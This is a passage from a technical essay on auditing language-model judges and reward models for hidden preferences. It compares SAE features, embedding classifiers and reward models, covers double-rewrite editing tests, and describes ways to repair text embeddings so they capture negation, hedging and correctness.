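Such a test is therefore most likely to find a proxy for what the judge prefers. Wedgwood and colleagues found that claude-sonnet-4.5 was the only judge to disfavour responses that express a personal stance without mentioning the limitations of AI. The judge could be favouring caution or the way Claude models write. To tell which, an auditor would first need to know how often each model family includes such disclaimers.

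The auditor could then have an unrelated model rewrite all the responses in the same style. After checking that the content is unchanged, the auditor would ask the judge to choose again. If the judge's preference for its own family becomes much smaller, style was probably an important cause. If it stays the same, the judge is more likely to be responding to the content.

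## Estimating what the audit missed or mislabelled

Contrast pairs test one suspected property at a time. They don't show how much of the judge's behaviour the features leave unexplained, or whether a feature that predicts the judge's choices also causes them. To find out, an auditor can compare the features with predictors that have more information, read the pairs where the features predict the wrong verdict, and edit responses to see whether the verdict changes.

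### Comparing predictors with more information

Movva and colleagues compared three ways of predicting human choices. One was a logistic regression on the 32 SAE features. Another was a logistic regression on the full embedding differences, from which the SAE had learned those features. The third was a reward model, made by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on the choices, which reads the prompt and the responses as text. These are their AUCs on five datasets:

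| Dataset | SAE features | Embedding differences | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 |

On average, the features' AUC is about 0.09 below the reward model's. About a third of that loss occurs between the embeddings and the features, and the rest between the text and the embeddings. Movva and colleagues measure the first loss by the share of the embeddings' gain over guessing that the features keep. On HH-RLHF, the embeddings score 0.147 above the 0.5 AUC of guessing and the features score 0.087 above it, so the features keep 59% of the gain. The average over the five datasets is 84%. The features keep an average of 67% of the reward model's gain, but this ranges from 93%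 on LMArena to 30% on HH-RLHF, so the average is a poor guide to any one dataset.

The loss between embeddings and features is the easier one to interpret. Both predictors are linear and use the same vectors, so the difference is mostly information that the SAE discarded. Even 128 units did not improve predictions, which suggests that the lost information is spread over many weak directions rather than concentrated in a few missing units.

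The gap between text and embeddings has several possible causes. The reward model can use the prompt, non-linear combinations of properties, and details that the encoder dropped. Correctness may also explain part of the gap, but Movva and colleagues didn't test this.

They did test whether the prompt helps. Adding the prompt's embedding to a linear classifier can't help much, because the responses are in random order and the prompt alone can't predict whether A or B will win. The classifier needs terms that combine the prompt with each response. Adding these raised the AUC by only 0.009 on average, but by 0.027 on HH-RLHF, which is about a fifth of the gap between the classifier and the reward model on that dataset.

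A predictor can be less accurate even when it has more information. When Movva and colleagues gave the classifier both response embeddings instead of their difference, its accuracy fell. The two embeddings contain everything in their difference, so the classifier must have used them less well, probably because it had to learn twice as many weights from the same data. A small gap between two predictors can therefore mean that the one with more information was badly trained. An auditor should try several sizes and settings for that predictor, as Movva and colleagues did for the reward model. An 8-billion-parameter version predicted choices on Community Alignment with 68.7% accuracy, against 68.6% for the smaller one, so size was not limiting its accuracy.

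A real gap in AUC can be small even when the missing preference is important. Suppose the features have an AUC of 0.700, and the judge decides 2% of pairs entirely by whether a response contains dangerous medical advice, which the features don't capture. A predictor with an added feature for such advice would rank those pairs perfectly. Each comparison in the AUC is between one positive and one negative case, and the probability that both come from the other 98% of pairs is 0.98² ≈ 0.96. The new AUC is 0.96 × 0.700 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.712. The gain of 0.012 is the same as the difference between features and embeddings on LMArena, which looks negligible in the table.

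### The gap in the judge audit

Wedgwood and colleagues compared five sets of 32 features as predictors of the judges' choices. Three came from the embedding differences. The other two came from a neural network that had learned to predict the verdicts:

| Source of the features | Interpretable features | gpt-5.1 | claude-sonnet-4.5 | gemini-3-flash-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA on the differences | 4 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
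| SAE on the differences | 18 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 128-unit SAE, keeping the 32 most predictive units | 7–17 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| PCA on the network | 0–4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| SAE on the network | 4–6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

For gpt-5.1, the best gain over guessing rises from 0.13 to 0.31, which Wedgwood and colleagues describe as a 138% improvement. But at most 6 of the network's 32 features had a description that passed the fidelity test, so the auditor can tell that something is missing but not what it is.

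Wedgwood and colleagues attribute the gap to non-linearity, but the network also had the advantages of training on the verdicts and receiving the prompt's embedding. Its inputs included the prompt and response vectors multiplied element by element. For vectors of length one, these products add up to the cosine between prompt and response, so even a linear predictor could use them to measure how closely a response matches its prompt.

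The results on human choices suggest that these advantages are fairly small. A linear classifier trained on those choices gained 0.03 in AUC by using the full embeddings instead of the SAE features, and terms combining prompt and response added another 0.01. If the same held for gpt-5.1, the AUC would rise from 0.61 to about 0.65, still far below 0.81. Judges may use the prompt more consistently than people do, but the comparison makes non-linearity a plausible explanation for much of the gap.

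The way Wedgwood and colleagues split the data allows another explanation. They trained the network on 80% of the pairs, then trained a logistic regression on the network's features, again using 80% of the pairs, and measured the AUC on the rest. They don't say whether both steps held out the same pairs. If they drew the second split independently, the network had already been trained on the verdicts for about 80% of the pairs in the final test.

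The network has about 3.2 million weights and was trained on about 22,000 pairs, so it could memorise some verdicts. Wedgwood and colleagues took precautions against this, such as stopping the training when predictions on held-out pairs no longer improved. But if the network's AUC were 0.84 on training pairs and only 0.70 on new ones, a test set with 80% training pairs would give an AUC of about 0.81, and most of the apparent advantage would come from memorisation.

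To resolve most of this uncertainty, the auditor should set aside one group of pairs at the start and use it only for the final test. The auditor should train four predictors on the same remaining pairs: a linear and a non-linear one, each with and without the prompt. Wedgwood and colleagues mention one of these four, a logistic regression on the network's own inputs, but they don't include its score in their comparison of methods.

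An AUC of 1 is also the wrong target when a judge has a position bias. Claude chose the second response in 61.2% of pairs. If position alone decided some pairs and the text decided the rest, position would have to decide 22.4% of all pairs. A perfect predictor that used only the text would then have an AUC of about 0.91. This figure is rough because position may not affect Claude in such a simple way.

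### Reading the pairs where the features fail

Once the auditor knows that something is missing, the most direct way to identify it is to read pairs. The auditor uses the features to predict the verdicts on held-out pairs, then reads the wrong predictions in order of confidence, starting with the pairs where the prediction strongly favoured one response and the judge chose the other. If the judge's choices in these pairs have something in common, it may be the missing preference.

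The other predictors help to separate different kinds of failure:

| SAE features | Classifier on the embeddings | Model that reads the text | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The SAE lost the property |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The embedding lacks the property, or the classifier couldn't use it |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Chance, position or another cause outside the text |

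Pairs in the last row waste the most time, because a reader can always find some difference between two responses and mistake it for the reason for the verdict. The auditor can identify many of these pairs by asking the judge again in both orders, and can set aside any pair whose verdict changes.

Some confident errors will remain even if the features miss nothing systematic. If a well-calibrated predictor gives one response a 90% chance of winning in each of 1,000 pairs, it will be wrong in about 100 of them. The auditor therefore needs to compare the errors with pairs where the predictor was just as confident but right. Suppose the response it favoured contains a factual mistake in 40 of 100 errors. This is strong evidence that the judge rejects mistakes if the favoured response contains a mistake in only 5 of 100 comparison pairs, but no evidence if it does in 40 of them.

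The reader should mark the mistakes without knowing which group a pair belongs to or which response won. Otherwise, the reader can easily fit a broad explanation to almost any choice. In Movva and colleagues' check, even inactive features matched a third of the raters' explanations. A language model, preferably one unrelated to the judge, can do some of the reading.

Reading the errors can reveal a preference that no feature represents. The auditor should still read pairs over a range of each feature's activations, as Movva and colleagues recommend, because those pairs can show that the feature's description is misleading.

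### Editing a response and asking again

Measuring features and reading responses can suggest a cause but can't confirm it. To test it, the auditor changes one property of a response, keeps everything else the same and reruns the judge.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines a judge as biased if its average score changes when responses are edited in ways that preserve their facts and logic. One such edit adds a statement that the response has been carefully revised. The definition doesn't apply to edits that introduce a factual error, since a good judge should change its score for those.

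For most properties, it is impossible to edit a response so that only that property changes, so *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) treats rewrites by a language model as approximations. A model asked to make a response friendlier may also correct its spelling or make it longer, and the judge may be reacting to those changes.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, reduce this problem by rewriting twice. If *y* is a response with the property, *y*′ is a rewrite without it, and *y*″ is a rewrite of *y*′ that restores it. The estimated effect on a reward model's score *R* is

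$$\delta = R(y'') - R(y')$$

The comparison uses only *y*′ and *y*″, not the original response. Both have been through the rewriting model, so if the model always corrects spelling, both have correct spelling and the effect cancels out.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on a property that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typing errors only to the reviews that do. One review starting with "It" scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with "Great", corrected the errors without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two scores would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o restored the "It", the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gave an estimate of zero. Over the whole dataset, the double rewrite also gave an effect close to zero, while the simpler methods found a larger false effect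 as the number of typing errors grew.

For real reward models, comparing average scores also gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than the double rewrite did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' known length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice for the test cost them only about $60.

Double rewriting works only if a rewrite's side effects are the same in both directions and do not change how much the property itself affects the judge's score. A test of detail can easily break the first condition, because a model may invent facts when adding detail but has no need to when removing it. The detailed version would then contain more errors, and a judge that scores only correctness would appear to penalize detail. The auditor can avoid this by giving the rewriting model a list of verified facts to add.

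### Editing tests on judges

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting to test three language-model judges: Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-4o and Claude-3.7-Sonnet. They made responses longer, more structured, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, using 100 questions for each property. For each question, each judge and three people chose between the two rewritten versions.

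The judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, and people about half the time. With 100 questions, the margin of error on the human figure is about ±10 percentage points, so the difference is much too large to be chance. The judges also differed strongly from people on length and vagueness. These judges are older than the ones in the embedding-based audit, so the percentages may not apply to newer models.

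Human choices matter for interpreting such a test because an edit can show that a property influences the judge, but people may want that property too. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests of reward models, structured responses won very often, yet structure was the property on which the models disagreed with people least.

Asking a judge to choose between two versions of the same response can also exaggerate a property's importance. The versions are otherwise almost identical, so even a very weak preference can decide the verdict. To measure how much the preference matters in practice, the auditor should put each version into the original pair and count how often the judge's choice changes. A judge might choose the flattering version 80% of the time in a direct comparison, but change its verdict in only 3% of the original pairs.

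The auditor should also check how stable the judge's verdicts are without the edit. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) tests four judges with spelling and punctuation changes that don't add, remove or reorder content words. An auditor can use similar edits as a placebo. If adding detail changes 6% of verdicts and the placebo changes 5%, there is little evidence that detail matters. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* also reports the judges' accuracy on the unedited pairs, which helps to distinguish a judge misled by an edit from one that was already unreliable.

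Editing tests show that an explanation can predict a model's choices without identifying their cause. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o explain why three reward models scored one response above another. They tested each explanation by adding the proposed property to the losing response and removing it from the winning one. The explanations predicted the preferred response with 75% to 79% accuracy, but only 35% to 38% of them passed both tests.

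Even among these passes, many may be due to chance. If an edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, a quarter of all explanations would pass both tests by chance. Adding the proposed property raised the score in only 46% to 50% of cases, no better than chance. Some correct explanations may have failed because the rewrite damaged the response in other ways, so the true share of wrong explanations is uncertain. He and colleagues then trained smaller models to produce explanations that pass, which raised the share passing both tests to between 38% and 48%.

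### A preference that the judge doesn't have

A simple example shows how an audit can name the wrong cause. Suppose a judge picks the correct response 90% of the time and cares about nothing else. In 70% of pairs, the correct response is also the more detailed one. In 100 pairs, we would expect these choices:

| | Pairs | Judge picks the more detailed response |
|---|---|---|
| The more detailed response is correct | 70 | 63 |
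| The more detailed response is wrong | 30 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 66 |

The more detailed response wins 66% of the time and the less detailed one 34%. If the SAE has a unit for detail but none for correctness, the audit will give detail a win-rate difference of +32 percentage points, although detail has no influence on the judge. In general, if the judge picks the correct response with probability *a*, and the correct response is more detailed with probability *q*, the difference is

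$$\Delta = (2a-1)(2q-1)$$

Here this is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The false preference disappears only if the judge chooses at random or detail is unrelated to correctness. It is larger for a better judge, because *a* is higher.

As with hedging, controlling for length doesn't solve the problem. If every response has 200 words, length can't explain any of the choices, so the regression leaves the 32 points unchanged. If detailed responses tend to be longer, the control removes only the part of the link between detail and correctness that length accounts for.

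Controlling for correctness would work, because the judge picks a correct response 90% of the time whether or not it is the more detailed one. Movva and colleagues used a similar control on LMArena, where avoiding sexual content had a win-rate difference of −14 points. To test whether this only reflected users' dislike of refusals, they controlled for the refusal feature, and the effect persisted. It did not change when they removed the 8.8% of pairs with an explicit refusal. A language model can easily recognise a refusal, but controlling for correctness requires the auditor to know which response is correct.

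Controlling for correctness with imperfect labels removes less of the false effect than we might expect. Suppose the auditor has a language model mark the correct response in each pair, and it is right 80% of the time. When it marks response A as correct, it is right in 90% of the pairs where A is more detailed but only 63% of those where A is less detailed. The judge therefore still chooses the more detailed responses more often. The audit would report a 22-point preference for detail, and the control would remove less than a third of the false effect.

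In this example, reading the errors would reveal that the true cause is correctness. If the auditor predicts that the judge will always pick the more detailed response, 34 of the 100 predictions are wrong. The more detailed response is incorrect in 27 of those 34 pairs (79%), but in only 3 of the 66 pairs where the prediction was right (5%). An editing test would then confirm the cause, because adding accurate detail to a response wouldn't change how often it wins, but replacing a correct answer with a wrong one would.

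### A real bias that the audit hides

The same mechanism can make a biased judge look neutral. Suppose a second judge picks the correct response 90% of the time when that response is more detailed than the wrong one, but only 60% of the time when it is less detailed. This bias is harmful because the judge picks many more wrong answers when they are the more detailed ones. Suppose also that the correct response is more detailed in only 20% of the judge's pairs, perhaps because the wrong answers come from a model that writes elaborate explanations.

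The more detailed response then wins 90% of the time in 20% of the pairs and 40% of the time in the other 80%. Overall, it wins 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 50% of the time, so the win-rate difference is zero. The judge's preference for detail and its preference for correct answers cancel out. The same may have happened with Gemma 4 on Yin and colleagues' citation pairs.

An editing test separates the two preferences because it changes the amount of detail without changing which response is correct. For the second judge, making a correct response more detailed than its rival raises its chance of winning from 60% to 90%. The same edit raises a wrong response's chance from 10% to 40%. The two judges compare as follows:

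| | Judge without the bias | Judge with the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Win-rate difference for detail in the audit | +32 points | 0 points |
| Effect of adding detail in an editing test | 0 points | +30 points |

A developer who wanted a judge that elaborate answers can't mislead, and who relied on the audit alone, would choose the wrong one.

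## Repairing the embedding

An auditor who knows that an embedding represents some property weakly can try to strengthen that representation before training the SAE. The repair that takes the least compute multiplies the numbers in stored vectors by fixed weights. The one that takes the most replaces the text encoder with several language-model steps for every response. Nobody seems to have used any of these repairs in a published audit of a judge, so the evidence for them comes from other tasks.

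### Reweighting the coordinates

Cao starts from the hypothesis that general-purpose embeddings already contain information about negation but give it too little influence on the cosine. The method uses triplets of a text *T*, a paraphrase *P* and a negated copy *N*. A cosine is a sum with one term for each coordinate (each number in the vector), so we can calculate how much coordinate *k* helps to place the paraphrase closer than the negation:

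$$v^k = \frac{T^k P^k}{\|T\|\,\|P\|} - \frac{T^k N^k}{\|T\|\,\|N\|}$$

Cao averages this contribution over the training triplets and divides the averages by the largest one, which gives $\bar{v}^k$. The weight of each coordinate is then

$$w^k = \frac{e^{a\bar{v}^k}}{\sum_i e^{a\bar{v}^i}}$$

The number *a* sets how strongly the weights favour helpful coordinates. At *a* = 0 all the weights are equal and the cosines don't change. Cao tried values from 0 to 5 on the training data and kept the best. We multiply every embedding by the weights, coordinate by coordinate, before computing cosines.

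Let *T* = (6, 3, 2) be the embedding of a text, *P* = (6, −2, 3) that of its paraphrase and *N* = (6, 3, −2) that of its negation, with coordinates for subject, wording and negation. Each vector has length 7, so the cosine of *T* with the paraphrase is 36/49 = 0.73, and its cosine with the negation is wrongly higher, at 41/49 = 0.84. The three coordinates contribute 0, −0.31 and 0.20 to the paraphrase cosine minus the negation cosine, or 0, −1.5 and 1 after dividing by the largest. With *a* = 1, the weights are 0.25, 0.06 and 0.69. Multiplying each coordinate by its weight changes the cosine to 0.97 with the paraphrase and 0.10 with the negation. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates and probably none that represents only negation, so the improvement is much smaller.

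On SemAntoNeg, the test that combines negation with antonyms, Cao learned the weights from part of the questions and tested them on the rest. These are the averages for the eight newer general-purpose encoders:

| Examples used to learn the weights | Correct on SemAntoNeg |
|---|---|
| None (original embeddings) | 59.2% |
| 200 | 73.7% |
| 500 | 75.1% |
| 1,000 | 75.2% |

Most of the gain comes from the first 200 examples. Encoders built on large language models improved too, from an average of 65.1% to 77.0% with 200 examples.

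On the simpler test, where the encoder has to place a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to its negation, accuracy rose from 77.3% to 81.9%. The weights learned on this test slightly lowered the correlation between the cosines and human similarity ratings, from 86.6 to 85.7 out of 100. Cao doesn't report this correlation for the SemAntoNeg weights, which changed the results much more and might therefore lower it more.

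The weights are the same for every text and can't add information about any particular one, so if they help on new examples, the information must already have been in the vectors. This is strong evidence that the encoders represent negation in short sentences, but the weights may amplify something narrower than negation in general. When Cao applied the weights from the simpler test to SemAntoNeg, accuracy rose by only 2.4 points on average, and by less than 0.1 points for two encoders. An auditor should therefore learn the weights from the kinds of negation that occur in the judged responses.

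Reweighting could also change which units an SAE learns. In the earlier estimate, a unit for negation would have reduced the reconstruction error by 3.7, while a competing unit would have reduced it by 9.5. Squared error grows with the square of a weight, so if reweighting made the negation part of each difference 1.7 times larger and left the rest unchanged, the 3.7 would become about 10.7. Learning the negation unit would then reduce the error more than learning the competing one. Reweighting needs only the vectors, so it works even with an encoder whose internals are not public.

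### Instructions given to the encoder

Some encoders accept an instruction, such as "What does the customer feel?", along with the text, and give the same text a different vector under a different instruction. Developers train them contrastively as usual, except that the instruction determines which texts count as related. An article about a business deal in Japan is related to other business news if the instruction is about topic, and to other news from Japan if it is about location.

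*Answer is All You Need* (2024) introduced a test of whether an encoder follows such instructions. Each test item is a set of three customer messages. The first shares its intent with one of the others and its emotion with the remaining one, so the right match depends on whether the encoder is instructed to match by intent or by emotion. An encoder that ignores the instruction gets one of the two matches right and scores 100, while one that always follows it scores 200. Luo and Chatziafratis (2026) report in *Lend Me Your Eyes* that Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B scored 100 without an instruction and 190 with one.

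The instruction clearly changes which texts the encoder treats as similar. Attention Relay, a method Luo and Chatziafratis developed for encoders that take no instructions, can help show whether the instruction also changes what the vectors contain. A language model reads the text and then a question about it. The method passes the model's attention weights on the words of the text, taken just before it answers, to the encoder, which uses them to combine its token vectors into one. The encoder never processes the question itself. With all-mpnet-base-v2, which normally weights all tokens equally, the score on the customer messages rose from 100 to 136.

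They then trained probes on the embeddings before and after this change. For news articles of several hundred words, a probe could read the country from the original embeddings with 94% to 96% accuracy. Asking about the location changed that accuracy by at most one point, but it improved the grouping of articles by country by 15 to 27 points. The location was already in the vectors, and the question only gave it more influence. But for sentences of about 30 words in which the encoder had to represent the type of one marked name, the question raised the probe's accuracy by 3 to 11 points, because plain averaging had diluted the name among the other words.

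Plain averaging also dilutes the two-token hedge in the earlier example, giving it 0.5% of the weight in a 400-token response. If a question about certainty led the language model to put 20% of its attention on those two tokens, their weight would be 40 times larger, and their contribution to the squared distance, which determines what an SAE learns, would be about 1,600 times larger.

But attention can only select words that are in the text. For four of the five encoders, asking about the location helped two to six times as much when the article named the country as when the article only implied it. A question about hedging can direct attention to "perhaps", and a question about the advice can direct it to "do not". A question about truth seems less likely to help, because selecting "Madrid" doesn't show whether Madrid is the right answer. The tests covered topics, places, emotions, intents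 and types of names, relations and events, but not negation or truth. Of the four encoders Cao tested that take instructions, only two handled negation better than other encoders of similar size.

An auditor might want to use the user's prompt as the instruction, so that "Yes, that is safe" gets a different vector after each question. The closest test gives every pair of sentences its own instruction. Qwen3-Embedding's similarity scores with instructions had a rank correlation of −0.02 with the correct answers on this test, so the instructions didn't help. With Attention Relay, five encoders reached 0.07 to 0.20, which is still low. Luo and Chatziafratis speculate that instruction training teaches an encoder to shift all the embeddings for a task together, rather than to pick out the relevant words. If they are right, this would be a serious problem for an audit, because subtracting one response's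 embedding from the other's cancels any shift they share.

Better grouping also doesn't guarantee that an encoder responds properly when the instruction changes, as *CIM-Embed* (2026) found for embeddings that combine images and text. The auditor can check this by embedding the same pairs under two instructions and comparing the features.

Each new instruction also requires encoding every response again, which for the judge audit would mean about 55,000 responses per instruction. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, avoid this by transforming the stored vectors:

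- A language model summarises about 3,000 sample texts with the instruction in mind.
- An ordinary encoder embeds the summaries, and a clustering method sorts them into 50 groups.
- The language model names the groups and assigns each original text to one of them.
- Training then fits a linear map that moves the embeddings of texts in the same group closer together and pushes the groups apart. A second map has to recover the original vectors, which limits how much general information the first one discards.

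Like Cao's weights, this map can't add information about a text, but it can combine coordinates and so strengthen a property spread over many of them. Feng and colleagues report that it was 6 to 300 times faster on large datasets than earlier instruction-following methods. The auditor could also embed the summaries themselves. A one-sentence summary of a response's recommendation would dilute a "not" much less than the full response does, provided the language model summarises the recommendation correctly.

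### Fine-tuning for negation and hedging

Fine-tuning changes the encoder itself, so it could add information that the original vectors lack. Truong and colleagues built their training data from about 31,000 sentences. GPT-3.5 negated each sentence in four ways: with "not", with a word such as "no" or "nobody", with a prefix or suffix such as "un-", and with a word of opposite meaning. It also hedged each sentence in two ways, with a single word such as "reportedly" and with a phrase such as "not entirely clear". Each triple has the original sentence, a hedged copy as the positive and a negated copy as the negative. Four negations and two hedges give eight combinations per sentence, or 248,000 triples in total.

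They fine-tuned all-mpnet-base-v2 on these triples with a loss of the same form as InfoNCE. The results were good on negation and mixed on everything else:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| NevIR (guessing gives 25) | 8.1 | 40.6 |
| Average of four negation tests | 32.1 | 54.2 |
| Classification | 65.1 | 69.7 |
| Retrieval | 43.1 | 35.8 |
| Clustering | 43.7 | 36.9 |
| Average of 56 general datasets | 58.8 | 57.1 |

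The overall average fell by less than two points, but retrieval and clustering scores each fell by about seven. An audit that searches for unlisted preferences relies on the embeddings' general structure, so these losses are a reason not to use the fine-tuned encoder for the whole audit.

The fine-tuned encoder corrected the earlier example. The cosine of "Global warming is real" with the sentence that calls it a hoax fell from 0.81 to 0.39. The cosine with the sentence that says there is not enough evidence fell from 0.72 to 0.58, and the cosine with "There is no doubt that global warming is real" rose from 0.78 to 0.85. The three sentences are now ranked by how closely they agree with it. The "no doubt" sentence moved closer even though it contains "no", so the encoder doesn't treat every negative word as a reversal.

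The same training may make the embedding worse at encoding hedging. The hedged copies are the positives, so the loss rewards the encoder for placing "I will probably go to school" near "I will go to school". This is reasonable if the aim is to separate doubt from denial, but it could shrink the difference between hedged and confident responses and make a judge's bias against hedging harder to find. Truong and colleagues note that none of their benchmarks explicitly measures hedging, so we don't know how large this effect is.

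The hedged sentences did help preserve the encoder's other abilities. On a smaller set of 16 general datasets, the original encoder averaged 60.7. Training on negation alone lowered this to 56.3, training on negation and hedging together lowered it to 57.3, and training on hedging alone raised it to 61.0.

To detect hedging, an auditor would need different triples, with an equally confident paraphrase as the positive and the hedged copy as the negative. Truong and colleagues use the hedged copy as the positive, so the two sets of triples conflict and the auditor would probably need two encoders.

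### Fine-tuning for agreement between answers

Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder to recognise whether two answers to the same question state the same fact. The encoder reads the question and one answer together and produces a single vector. For training, they had Llama-3.1-8B answer each question several times, and another language model marked the answers as correct or incorrect. A triplet consists of two correct answers, *a* and *p*, and an incorrect answer *n* to the same question. With *s* as the cosine, the loss for one triplet is

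$$L = \max\big(0,\; s(a,n) - s(a,p) + 0.2\big)$$

The loss is zero when the two correct answers are more similar to each other than to the incorrect one by at least 0.2. Suppose two correct answers have a cosine of 0.36 because one is a full sentence and the other a single word, and the incorrect answer has a cosine of 0.91 with the full sentence. The loss is then 0.91 − 0.36 + 0.2 = 0.75. If training changes the cosines to 0.80 for the correct pair and 0.45 for the mismatched pair, the loss is zero.

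They tested the encoder inside existing methods that estimate a language model's uncertainty from how much 20 sampled answers disagree. With the new encoder, the best mean AUC for detecting wrong answers rose from 0.68 to 0.76. Results improved in 120 of 126 settings (seven uncertainty methods on 18 model-dataset pairs). The encoder's training data came from none of these models or datasets, so it seems to have learned something general about short answers.

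The choice of negatives mattered more than anything else they varied:

| Training | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.679 |
| Correct pairs only, no negatives | 0.650 |
| Negatives from other questions | 0.705 |
| Incorrect answers to the same question | 0.759 |

Negatives from other questions helped less because they are easy to tell apart by topic. By comparison, removing the question from the input lowered the AUC only to 0.742, and starting from any of six encoders gave an AUC between 0.750 and 0.759. An auditor who fine-tunes an encoder should therefore put most of the effort into negatives that differ from the original only in the property of interest.

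This encoder learns whether two answers agree, not which of them is true, as its scores for Madrid and Paris showed earlier. The correctness labels only determine which answers go into a triplet, and the loss depends only on how similar the answers are to each other. The AUC of 0.76 measures how well disagreement among many answers reveals that a model is wrong, so a model that repeats the same mistake 20 times will look certain.

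In an audit, the encoder would make the difference between a right and a wrong response larger, but the differences would still point in unrelated directions, so an SAE would still struggle to learn a unit for correctness. The encoder is more useful if the auditor has a reference answer *r* for each question. The auditor can then calculate *s*(A, *r*) − *s*(B, *r*), which is positive when response A agrees better with the reference, and test whether this number predicts the verdicts, without using an SAE. This test should work best for short answers with one key fact, like those in the experiments, because a long response can agree with the reference on the main point and be wrong about several others.

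### Representations made for arguments

Another option is to build a new representation for one kind of content. *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis* does this for arguments. A language model splits each argument into premises and a conclusion and breaks the conclusion down into its logical consequences. An entailment model then checks which premises and consequences of two arguments mean the same. The similarity of arguments *a* and *b* is

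$$\mathrm{sim}(a,b) = \sigma\,\frac{\text{shared premises}}{\text{all distinct premises}} + (1-\sigma)\,\frac{\text{shared consequences}}{\text{all distinct consequences}}$$

where σ sets how much the premises count. Suppose two arguments share one of three distinct premises. The first concludes that the earth is round and the second that it is round and blue. "Round and blue" has four distinct consequences (round, blue, round or blue, and round and blue), and the first conclusion shares one of them. With σ = 0.5, the similarity is 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 1/4 = 0.29. A variant of PCA then turns the table of similarities between all the arguments into a vector for each one.

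In theory, two arguments get the same full vector only if they are logically equivalent, so the full vector loses no logical information. In practice, this depends on the language model splitting the arguments correctly, and the experiment keeps only 100 dimensions of each vector.

The experiment used 1,137 arguments for or against positions on doping, vaccines and cryptocurrencies. Five classifiers had to identify which side each argument was on. Their scores are F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases found. Logical embeddings scored higher than text-embedding-3-small with all five classifiers. The largest gap was 0.869 against 0.780, and the smallest was 0.884 against 0.872. All the scores come from one split with about 340 test arguments, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

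The method can identify someone's side in a debate without recognising whether their reasoning is valid. The theory defines an argument as premises that entail their conclusion, which excludes invalid arguments. If we ignore that and apply the formula to the valid and invalid arguments about trainees from the section on reasoning, they have the same conclusion and share one of three distinct premises. With σ = 0.5, their similarity is 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.67. The method would clearly separate the two arguments, but the vectors wouldn't show which one is valid. An auditor could add that information by using the entailment model to check whether each response's premises support its conclusion.

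This repair also takes the most computation. It needs several language-model calls for every response, and comparing each response in the judge audit with every other would take about 1.5 billion comparisons. A sample of 1,000 pairs would need about 2 million. The auditor can trace every similarity back to the clauses that matched, which isn't possible with a cosine. But many responses, such as a recipe or a poem, contain no argument to analyse.

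### Naming the property in advance

All of these repairs require the auditor to choose a property first. Reweighting and fine-tuning need examples of the property, an instruction has to specify it, and using logical embeddings means choosing arguments as the property. The main reason to audit a judge with embeddings is to find preferences that nobody had listed, and choosing a property first seems to defeat that purpose.

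A further objection is that a named property can usually be tested more directly. For example, reversing a text's recommendation can show whether a judge notices the change, without using any embedding.

A defender of repairs can reply that the auditor can use both the repaired and the original embeddings. Negation, factual correctness, valid reasoning and hedging are known weak points, and the list is short enough to cover separately for every judge. The auditor can still use the original embeddings to search for preferences that aren't on the list. Cao recommends the same division for other uses, with the reweighted vectors only for tasks that depend on negation.

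The reply is most convincing when the named property covers many possible preferences. An embedding that represents negation more strongly might let an SAE learn separate units for "advises against calling an ambulance" and "says that no permit is needed". The auditor could then discover that a judge dislikes one of these, whereas an editing test would require the auditor to think of it first. So a repair can still support discovery, but only within the kind of property it strengthens.

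The reply is weaker for factual correctness, because none of the repairs produces a feature for truth, and checking responses against reference answers is simpler than fine-tuning an encoder to compare them. The reply also assumes that the list of weak properties is complete. Researchers found these weaknesses by testing properties they already suspected, so embeddings may represent others just as poorly. Comparing the embeddings with a model that reads the text can show that something is missing, but not which repair would recover it. Using vectors from a judge or another language model might depend less on knowing the weak properties in advance.

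Covering the list also makes weak preferences harder to detect. An audit with 32 features and a 5% significance level would produce 1.6 false discoveries on average if the judge had no preferences. Testing the original embeddings and four repaired versions would raise this to 160 features and an average of 8 false discoveries. A Bonferroni correction for the larger number of features lowers the significance threshold for each one from 0.0016 to 0.0003, so the audit could miss a real but weak preference.

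Before repairing an embedding, the auditor should test whether the judge responds to the property the embedding fails to encode. For negation, the auditor can reverse the main recommendation in a few hundred varied responses. If the verdict hardly ever changes, a better representation of negation is unlikely to reveal much about that judge. If it often changes, the repaired embeddings can help identify which kinds of recommendation matter.

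## Using the internal representations of the judge or another language model

A text encoder doesn't have to choose between two responses, so its embeddings can omit a date or a "not" with little effect on its performance. If a judge consistently picks the response with the right date, its internal activations must contain information about the date, because its verdict is computed from them. An auditor could therefore extract features from these activations, or from those of another language model, instead of from text embeddings.

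### What the judge's activations must contain

Suppose a judge answers immediately, without writing out its reasoning. Let *X* be its whole input: the instructions, the prompt and both responses in order. Let *H* be all the activations at one layer, with one vector for every token, and let *Y* be the verdict. The judge computes *H* from *X*, and its later layers compute *Y* from *H* alone. The data processing inequality then applies in both directions and gives

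$$I(Y;H) = I(Y;X)$$

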